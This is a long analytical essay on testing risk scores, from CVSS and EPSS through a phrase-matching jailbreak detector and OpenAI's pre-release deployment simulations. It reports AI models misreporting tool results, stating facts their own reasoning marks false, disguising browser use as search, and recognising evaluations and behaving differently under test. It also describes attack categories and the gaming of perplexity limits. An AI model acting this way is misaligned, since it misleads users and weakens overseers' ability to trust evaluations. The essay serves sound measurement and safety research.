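The other objection is to how organisations use the scores. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports the institute's view that too many organisations treat the base score, the one calculated above, as their risk from a flaw. The maintainers reply that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A user who wants to know the risk has to add information about current threats and the affected systems. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also warns that scores mean very different things depending on which metrics went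 into them.

The reply is fair as a definition, but it doesn't justify how people use the score. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Such a cutoff requires evidence that flaws at or above 4.0 are worth fixing and that those below can wait. The score also reflects more than damage, since up to 3.9 of its points come from how easy an attack is. If those ratings are informative, attackers should favour high-scoring flaws at least somewhat.

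### A case-control study

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested this with a case-control study, a method epidemiologists used to link smoking to lung cancer. In that example, researchers collect people who have the disease (cases) and similar people who don't (controls), then compare how many in each group smoked. This suits rare outcomes because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people to find a few who fall ill.

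The cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded attackers using, and the controls were similar flaws without such a record. The risk factor was a high CVSS score instead of smoking. The researchers drew flaws from three sources: the National Vulnerability Database, a public collection of exploit code (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and a list of exploits traded on the black market. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score reduced risk negligibly. In the 2014 journal version, they call this equivalent to choosing flaws at random. They also report there that published exploit code was a significantly better guide, and that fixing flaws with exploits on the black market reduced risk the most.

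Because the researchers choose how many cases and controls to include, we can't estimate from the study alone what share of high-scoring flaws attackers will use. Matching can also hide a real link between scores and attacks. If it makes controls resemble cases in properties that feed into the score, such as whether the attack works over a network, the two groups will have similar scores even if those properties attract attackers.

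Later data are somewhat more favorable to CVSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) compares ways of choosing which of about 239,000 flaws to fix, using the attacks that sensors detected in the following 30 days. The row for random choice can be calculated from the other figures.

| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers used | Share of attacked flaws covered |
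| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50.7% | About 4% | 50.7% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Highest EPSS probabilities | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

By this measure, a high CVSS score is about one and a half times as good as chance. But an organisation that fixed every high-scoring flaw would be fixing half of all known flaws, and 94% of that work would go to flaws that nobody attacked that month.

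### EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, EPSS, gives each published flaw a probability that someone will try to exploit it within 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3. The data on attempted attacks come from security companies and research groups with sensors around the world, and contain 6.4 million observations of 12,243 flaws over six and a half years. The researchers fitted a machine-learning model to 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its vendor, its age, its CVSS ratings and whether exploit code is public.

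The researchers trained the model on data up to October 2022, calculated each flaw's probability of being attacked as of 1 December, and compared these probabilities with the attacks detected that month. Fixing every flaw with a probability of at least 0.36 would have meant fixing 3.5% of all flaws. Of the flaws in this group, 78.5% were attacked, and the group included 67.8% of all the flaws that were attacked.

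The researchers' plot of stated probabilities against observed rates lies close to the diagonal, which is good evidence of calibration. They describe the Brier score of 0.0162 as very low, but nearly 8,000 of the 192,035 flaws were attacked that month, so giving every flaw the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's score was roughly 60% lower than that, which is an impressive improvement but a much smaller one than a score near zero suggests.

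This test is also easier than it looks, because a model can do well by recognising flaws that attackers already use. If sensors saw 12,243 flaws attacked over 78 months, an average of only about 157 a month were attacked for the first time, so most of the 8,000 flaws attacked in December must have been attacked before. Predicting a flaw's first attack is harder, and is often what a defender most wants.

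The data on actual attacks is also incomplete. Sensors can detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognise, and they cover public networks better than factories or medical devices. They record attempts whether or not the target was vulnerable, and can't always distinguish criminals from researchers. EPSS estimates the chance that such activity will be detected, not the chance that it will cause damage.

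FIRST began publishing the fifth and latest version of EPSS on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The company, which builds the model and sells support for it, says it also refined the calibration, but it gives no figures for this.

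### An independent test with a fixed budget

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS and version 4 of EPSS on a harder task. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. They then checked which flaws the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue during the next 180 days, excluding flaws already in the catalogue.

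| Flaws published | Later added | Expected from random choice | Caught by CVSS | CVSS range under other tie-breaks | Caught by EPSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 2.0 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

EPSS clearly did better in 2025. The 2026 result doesn't show which system was better, because it is based on only 11 flaws and a different way of breaking ties could reverse it. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added were on neither list.

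Ties are a serious problem for CVSS. In the 2025 group, flaws that scored exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, so the score alone did not determine most of the list. The researchers broke ties by publication date. In early 2026, 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8 for 589 places, and one that CISA later added to its catalog of exploited flaws missed the list because it was published in March instead of January. In practice, a security team that "fixes the highest CVSS scores first" is choosing among tied flaws by some other rule, perhaps the order in which its software lists them.

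The source of the scores also mattered. Most came from providers other than the National Vulnerability Database, and without those, CVSS would have caught only one of the 40 flaws and none of the 11. This fits the poor agreement that Wunder and colleagues found among people rating the same flaw.

### Four systems and 600 flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares how CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index scored 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index uses a neural network to estimate from a flaw's description how likely attackers are to exploit it. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems.

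Even that figure overstates the agreement, because the researchers included every flaw tied for a place in the top 100. The lists therefore held 198 flaws for CVSS, 102 for EPSS and as many as 279 for SSVC. If the four rankings were unrelated, lists of these sizes would still share two or three flaws on average.

Neither the low agreement between the systems nor the outcomes in this sample can show which system is best. Only 13 of the 600 flaws were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7 or higher, but it also scored more than half of all 600 that high. Testing SSVC against the catalogue is circular, because the researchers rated a flaw as actively exploited if it was in the catalogue. They also argue that CVSS should have scored all 13 above 9 because attackers were using them, but CVSS measures severity, not the likelihood of attack.

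### Does a good forecast have to exceed 0.5?

The study's main criticism of EPSS is based on a larger sample, all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. The researchers looked up each flaw's EPSS probability at the start of every month before CISA added it. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 0.5 in any of those monthly checks, and 275 had no earlier score. The researchers conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictive tool.

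The figure of 19.9% doesn't support that conclusion by itself. A calibrated forecast's average probability equals the base rate, so the share of flaws it rates 0.5 or more can't exceed twice the base rate. Otherwise, those flaws alone would push the average too high. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. At that rate, a calibrated forecast could give a probability of 0.5 or more to at most 2.8% of flaws.

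It could also give such a probability to far fewer. The forecast below is invented, but it is perfectly calibrated and matches the 2026 base rate.

| Stated probability | Flaws | Exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 0.6% | 93,600 | 560 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,400 |

Only 17% of the exploited flaws had a probability above 0.5. The researchers criticize EPSS for a slightly higher share. Yet a team that fixed only the top two groups, which contain 6.4% of all the flaws, would fix 60% of the exploited ones. The c statistic is 0.78.

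*Ties at the Top* describes a real software flaw that shows the same thing. A week after the flaw was published in December 2025, its EPSS probability was only 3.5%, which still put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the probability had risen to 64%, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in March.

A sample of only exploited flaws can't test calibration, because it leaves out the flaws that EPSS rated just as highly but nobody exploited. It can show only how many exploited flaws a given threshold would have caught.

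The catalogue also records a different outcome from the one EPSS forecasts. Jacobs and colleagues found that the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the flaws attacked in December 2022. The definition of exploitation strongly affects the base rate, and therefore the highest possible share of confident forecasts.

| Outcome | Base rate | Largest share a calibrated forecast can rate at 0.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
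| Any attempt detected in December 2022 | About 4% | About 8% |
| Exploitation, by the 2026 figure | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Added to CISA's catalogue 31 to 210 days after publication, 2025 | 0.10% | 0.2% |

The criticism is partly right. A perfect forecaster would have put every exploited flaw above 0.5, while EPSS reached 0.5 for only 19.9% of them. Even that figure seems generous, because EPSS had up to 43 monthly chances to reach 0.5 for each flaw. Anyone who waits for a probability of 0.5 before acting would miss about four in five of these flaws, and EPSS gives no warning about a flaw that attackers use before it has a score. But these are reasons to choose a lower threshold, based on the costs of attacks and repairs, and to keep other defences.

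### Replacing the number with a decision tree

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon also developed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). According to CERT/CC, the university's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws, its inputs are qualitative and its outputs are decisions, with no unjustified shift to numbers. CISA's version asks four questions:

- Is there evidence of active exploitation, only a public demonstration, or neither?
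- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control?
- Is the effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four instructions. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the usual time, and "Track*" means doing the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

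This avoids several faults that can be shown algebraically in a score, because it doesn't multiply ordinal ratings or use weights and decimal places that suggest false precision. A manager can also see which branch led to the instruction for a flaw, and dispute that branch.

The branches of the decision tree also need to be validated. Its four questions have 36 possible combinations of answers (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and people chose the instruction for each. Assigning "Track" to a combination implies that waiting is safe enough, just as a threshold of 7.0 does for flaws that score below it. Someone still has to check whether assessors give the same answers, whether "Act" flaws cause more harm than "Track" flaws when nobody intervenes, and whether organisations that follow the tree suffer less damage.

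SSVC's ratings of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws depended heavily on one answer. The researchers scored each flaw three times, assuming low, medium and high effects on mission and well-being. All 13 were in the top category when the effect was high. None were when it was low, and five fell to the lowest category despite being under attack. This is partly intended, since a flaw in a hospital's main system is more urgent to fix than the same flaw on a spare laptop. But a test of SSVC in one organisation may not apply to another that rates these effects differently.

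The decision tree makes some tests easier because it has only four outputs, each with a stated action. An organisation could count the incidents in each category and see whether it was right to wait. Testing all 36 paths separately would take far more incidents than most organisations have.

### What AI scores inherit from CVSS

When an AI score uses CVSS as an input, what it predicts depends partly on what CVSS predicts. In the EPSS comparison, high CVSS scores were only modestly better than chance at identifying flaws that attackers used. OWASP's guidance applies AIVSS scores to repair queues and release decisions. Those decisions depend on how likely harm is as well as how bad it would be, so CVSS's weak prediction of attacks matters even if AIVSS, like CVSS, is meant to measure severity.

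The agent factors in AIVSS can do little to separate flaws that tie near the top of the CVSS scale. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 can rise by at most 0.2, so a thousand such flaws would share only three possible unmitigated scores: 9.8, 9.9 and 10.0.

The threat multiplier in AIVSS doesn't help much either, because it scores a flaw with known attacks only 3% higher than one with a working demonstration. In December 2022, 53.2% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were attacked, about 13 times the rate for all flaws. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that evidence of attacks should affect the order of repairs much more than it does under AIVSS.

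Replacing the multiplier with EPSS would help only with ordinary software flaws. EPSS scores flaws listed in the public register, and many AI agent failures will never be listed. For example, an agent might gradually drift from its goal, or delete the wrong files without any attacker. EPSS gives no probability for these failures, and network sensors aren't designed to detect them. Even a well-tested forecast of attacks on software wouldn't show how likely they are.

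A useful first test would be whether AIVSS predicts incidents better than its own inputs do. An organisation could record each flaw's CVSS score, the sum of its agent factors and its final AIVSS score, then compare how well each measure ranks flaws that later lead to incidents above those that don't. If CVSS alone did as well as AIVSS, the extra ratings would be unnecessary for this purpose. If the agent factors alone did better than AIVSS, combining them with CVSS would be making the ranking worse.

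## Tests of hand-built scores on AI systems

Peak + Accumulation is a hand-built formula that scores a chatbot conversation for signs of an attack, meaning an attempt to make the AI model break its rules. It is meant for proxies, the programs that sit between an application and an AI model and decide which requests to let through. Because proxies have to decide quickly and cheaply, the formula searches each message for suspicious phrases and combines the results, without consulting another AI model. Corll (2026) tested it on 10,654 labelled conversations. Neither CORTEX nor AIVSS comes with a comparable test.

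### The Peak + Accumulation formula

Each category of phrase has a weight. Attempts to change the model's role have a weight of 0.5, and instructions planted for later use have 0.4. Claims of special authority and attempts to probe the model's limits have 0.3 each. A message scores the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1. The score for the whole conversation, which also can't exceed 1, is:

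Score = P + ρm + δ(k − 1) + βₑ + βᵣ

P is the highest score of any message, m is the share of messages that match at least one category, and k is the number of different categories matched. The diversity term, δ(k − 1), is 0 if nothing matches. Corll sets ρ at 0.45 and δ at 0.15. The bonus βₑ is 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three messages in a row, and βᵣ is 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Each is 0 otherwise. The proxy blocks any conversation that scores 0.7 or more.

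Suppose four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two suspicious ones match different categories. P is 0.5, m is 0.5 and k is 2, so the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875, and the proxy blocks it.

Corll designed the formula to replace an average of the message scores that weighted later messages up to twice as heavily as the first. That average would be only 0.23 here. It also can't reflect persistence, because 20 messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one such message.

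The new formula only partly solves this problem, because m is itself an average. A conversation of four messages that all match the 0.5 category gets a score of 0.95. If six harmless messages come before the same four, m falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.68, so the proxy lets the conversation through even though the evidence of an attack is the same.

### What the test measured

| Conversations | Number | Blocked |
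| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks written by hand | 9 | 9 |
| Attacks assembled from a collection of phrases | 579 | 525 |
| Harmless, written by hand | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless, with one suspicious message | 60 | 0 |
| Real conversations labelled harmless | 10,000 | 121 |

The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%.

The recall figure is weak evidence about real attacks because Corll built the test conversations from sentences belonging to four of the formula's own categories. The sentences came from a public dataset of adversarial prompts. Some conversations repeated one category, others mixed several, and others began with harmless messages. The test mainly shows that the formula can find planted phrases of the kinds it looks for. Corll acknowledges that the conversations are synthetic and writes that no public dataset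 of real attacks of this kind exists.

The 60 harmless conversations with one suspicious message were an even easier test. Each had three or four other messages, so m was at most 0.25. A message matching a single category could then score at most 0.5 + 0.1125, or about 0.61, so the formula could have failed only if one sentence matched two categories.

The 10,000 real conversations are the most informative part of the test. They come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and include role play and fiction that nobody wrote to suit the formula. But Corll used only conversations with at least three user messages, while the proxy starts scoring at two. In a two-message conversation, one phrase from the 0.5 category is enough to produce a score of 0.725 and a block, so short conversations may have more false alarms. The label "harmless" meant only that a filter had found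 no toxic language. Some of the 121 flagged conversations could therefore have been politely worded attacks, in which case the formula raised slightly fewer false alarms than reported.

Corll also tried the formula on two datasets of attacks that use innocent-looking language, and it caught none of them. Corll reports this openly and rules these attacks out of scope because a phrase search can't find an attack that has no suspicious phrases. That is a reasonable description of what the tool is for, but the paper's introduction cites gradual attacks of this sort as a reason to score whole conversations. A company choosing a defence also needs to know what share of all attacks it stops. If a third of the attacks on that company used innocent-looking language, recall would be about 61%, even if the formula caught the rest at the same rate as in the main test.

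### Tuning and the jump in recall

Corll chose ρ by trying values from 0.15 to 0.65. As ρ rose from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. If every message in a conversation matches the same category with a weight of 0.3, the conversation scores 0.3 + ρ. That score rises from 0.675 to 0.700 over the same step, so all such conversations cross the threshold together.

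The jump amounts to 73 of the 588 attacks. Its size depends on how many conversations of this type Corll built, so it doesn't show how real attacks would respond to a change in ρ. The final recall of 90.8% also doesn't show how close many of these cases are to the threshold. With ρ at the chosen value of 0.45, a conversation whose messages all fall into one of these categories scores 0.75. If one message in four is harmless, it scores 0.64 and passes.

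It is unclear whether Corll kept tuning separate from testing. The paper describes tuning on one part of the data and testing on a separate 20%. But the caption for the tuning results lists 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the same numbers as in the final test, and recall at the chosen value is 90.8% in both. The datasets listed in the paper also add up to 10,654 conversations, which is the stated size of the 20% alone.

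If Corll used the same conversations to choose ρ and to test the score, this probably had little effect on the results. Recall was 89.8% at ρ = 0.4 and 91.8% at ρ = 0.5, so any value in that range would have produced a similar result. The way Corll assembled the attacks is a much more serious limitation.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations. The formula flagged 655 conversations, of which 534 were attacks, a precision of 81.5%. Corll takes this as a sign that the phrase list is specific enough for production use. But precision depends on how common attacks are, and Corll chose the 5.5% share. The table applies the same error rates to a million conversations.

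| Share that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5%, as in the test | 50,122 | 11,357 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 12,009 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 12,019 | 0.75% |

If one in 1,000 conversations were an attack, the proxy would block about 13 innocent conversations for every attack it stopped. The formula could still help choose which conversations a person reads, because a flagged conversation would be 70 times as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Automatic blocking is harder to justify unless a successful attack does far more damage than interrupting 13 people.

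### Predicted and observed behaviour after release

The labels in Corll's test record whether a conversation contained an attack, not whether the AI model did anything wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions about OpenAI's models with what the models did after release. The researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. A third model, the grader, counts replies with any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

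The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. Its predictions are rates, so it doesn't test a hand-built score. But the observed rates are the kind of outcome data such a test needs, because they come with a count of all replies, including those with nothing wrong. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
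| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
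| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in false reports about tools almost exactly. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the models. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, for three models together. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction. Most of the correlation arises because some kinds of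 misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare.

A formal test did not support the claim that the simulation was more accurate overall than the old rates. The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the old rates on eight of them. A release committee most needs to hear about these behaviours, but it can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

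The simulation also underestimated the overall rate of disallowed content, which is the less safe direction of error. Across the 11 kinds, it predicted 222 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader later found 312. Recalibration could correct a consistent underestimate like this, but not a 21-fold error on a single behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5-fold.

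### Hard prompts compared with real use

OpenAI also tests new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave and uses the results in launch decisions. Williams and colleagues checked whether these hard prompts predicted if the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content would rise or fall over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts gave the right direction seven times and the simulation 12 times.

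Three of the six misses by the hard prompts were ties, all on extremism. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change. But in real use, the rate of extremist content ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so a perfect result on a fixed set of prompts doesn't mean that the failure never happens. Leaving out the ties narrows the gap, to seven out of ten for the hard prompts and nine out of ten for the simulation.

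The published figures also allow a small test of a hand-built composite. Suppose someone had ranked the four models by the plain average of their nine hard-prompt results. The table compares this average with the total rate of the nine kinds of content per 100,000 replies.

| Model | Average failure rate on hard prompts | Total predicted by simulation | Total observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | – | 195 |
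| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 182 | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 141 | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 208 | 274 |

The composite ranks GPT-5 as worse than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5 had the lowest observed rate and GPT-5.4 the highest. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0. The simulated totals put the three later models in the right order, though all three totals were too low.

Four models are far too few to reject the composite. A random ranking of four models would be correct one time in 24, and the difference between 225 and 233 is too small to mean much, since rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between models. The total also counts a mildly abusive reply the same as help with violence. But the exercise shows that a sensible-looking average of safety tests can easily fail to track behaviour in use. Scores for whole models are also hard to validate because a developer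 may release only a few models a year.

### How far to trust the comparison

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They improved the simulation in April, after the release but before looking at the results, and corrected two errors after looking. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over hard prompts, which is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if neither method were better, was 0.13 for the first predictions, 0.006 after the improvements and 0.047 after the corrections. Only the first predictions could have informed the decision to release the model. The researchers disclose all three results and say that the last shouldn't count as confirmation.

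The outcomes also aren't fully independent of the predictions, because the same grader produced both. If it missed half the false statements in both the simulation and real use, the two rates would agree, but each would be half the true figure. For some behaviours the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model whose reasoning became less open could appear to improve. A bad reply also doesn't always cause harm, since some users will notice a false statement and ignore it, while others may act on it.

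Outsiders could run a weaker version of the test. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent data. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the predictions were still right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. An outside auditor would still need the company's data to check whether the predictions were right.

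Agents are harder to simulate because their actions can change files and send messages. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use. They then predicted how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI, but compared simulated rates with real ones only for GPT-5.4, so the method's accuracy for a new agent is still unknown.

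### Incident databases as outcome data

Most organisations can't grade a million conversations, so public databases of AI incidents are a tempting substitute. They contain real events, some of them serious, and anyone can study them. But the number of reports depends on three things:

Expected reports = N × h × r

A risk score is supposed to predict h, the rate of harmful incidents per system. But an incident database records only the product N × h × r, where N is the number of systems in use and r is the share of incidents that someone reports.

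Suppose a database has 40 reports about booking agents and 10 about coding agents. If companies run 20,000 booking agents and 1,000 coding agents, there are 2 reports per 1,000 booking agents and 10 per 1,000 coding agents. If people report half of all booking incidents but only a tenth of coding incidents, the true rates are 4 and 100 per 1,000. Coding agents then have 25 times the incident rate of booking agents, despite having a quarter as many reports. No one could calculate these rates from the reports alone, because the database doesn't record how many agents are in use (N) or what share of incidents people report (r).

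Reporting is voluntary in most such databases, so r depends on whether anyone notices a failure and has a reason to publicise it. A car crash makes the news, but few users would detect calculator hacking. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that large language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their outputs. Such failures will be scarce in any database that relies on voluntary reports.

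Unequal reporting can also make a useless score look good. Suppose a company has 100 agents with high scores and 100 with low scores, and each group causes ten incidents. If staff watch the high-scoring agents closely and find eight of their ten incidents, but only two of the ten caused by low-scoring agents, the score will seem to identify agents that are four times as dangerous.

It can also be hard to tell which system or weakness caused an incident. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the fault might lie with the model, a badly designed tool, an unclear instruction or an attacker, and each explanation would be evidence for a different indicator. The categories also often overlap. Jackson and colleagues observe this in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, and describe AI risks as less standardised than those in other fields. Two people sorting the same reports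 could therefore produce different counts, and a score might match one person's counts but not the other's.

An organisation can get better data by recording every system it runs and looking for incidents in more than one way. Suppose it finds 40 incidents through customer complaints and 30 through an audit of its agents' logs, with 12 found both ways. The audit found 12 of the 40 incidents known from complaints, or 30%. If the two methods are independent, the audit found about 30% of all incidents, so the total is about 100, of which the organisation knows 58. If both methods tend to find the most conspicuous failures, the true total is higher.

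Public databases are more useful for finding gaps in a score. A single well-documented report of an agent that caused serious damage is enough to show designers what they left out, if no indicator would have distinguished that agent from a safe one. Researchers could also run a case-control study like Allodi and Massacci's, comparing agents in the database with similar agents that have no known incidents. CORTEX counts reports to set likelihood ratings, but the data can't support that use.

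### When a number becomes a limit

A score that predicts harm well can stop predicting it once decisions depend on the score, because developers then have a reason to change the number without changing the danger. A dispute between two AI companies in late 2026 shows several ways this could happen. The dispute concerns perplexity, a single measurement rather than a composite score, but the same problems apply to both.

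Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and there are n tokens:

Loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity = e^Loss

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

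Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were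 roughly equal.

These figures show that perplexity is a poor guide to capability across models with different training, but they are not evidence that perplexity or the capability index predicts harm.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be very capable, but if it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, and some changes to training might raise perplexity without any intent to cheat.

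Even honest companies could get different losses per token for equally good models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token will be 0.54 when the other's is 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in a shared text would remove this difference, but companies could still cheat.

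The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore keep the measured number down while increasing the danger.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. But this estimate comes from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies could improve their models only through later training and would probably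 put more effort into it, so the cap might slow them less.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect that people would notice the worst cheating and that companies could amend the standard over time. They also argue that an incomplete limit is better than none, provided it doesn't discourage stronger ones. This is a good argument for using perplexity as one limit among several. Kaplan, who suggests something similar, would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Separate limits on these would stop a good result on one from offsetting a bad result on another.

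An organisation that already uses a score as a gate can look for signs of gaming. Suppose that before the invented company introduced its threshold of 60, 40 agents scored from 55 to 59 and 38 scored from 60 to 64. A year later, 70 agents score in the lower range and 8 in the upper. Some developers may have made their agents safer, while others may have found ways to lower the score without doing so. The company could have independent assessors rescore a sample of the agents just below 60. It could also compare how often those agents have incidents with how often agents with the same scores had them before the gate existed.

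An AI system can also distort its own score by behaving differently during tests. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Scores that use test results as indicators would therefore be more trustworthy if the tests resembled real use as closely as the simulated conversations did.

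## Assessing harms that are rare or have not happened

All the tests of prediction so far have relied on counting harmful events. Nobody can count harms that have never occurred, such as a mass-casualty attack that an AI system made possible. A record with no such events is still evidence, but it rules out less than it may seem to.

### The rule of three

Suppose none of the invented company's 2,000 deployments gave anyone dangerous help with a weapon last year. If each deployment has the same chance p of doing so, and the deployments are independent, the probability of a clean record over n of them is:

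P(no events) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

Upper limit ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the company's year without incidents, it gives a limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 700.

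| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at 2,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,500 years |
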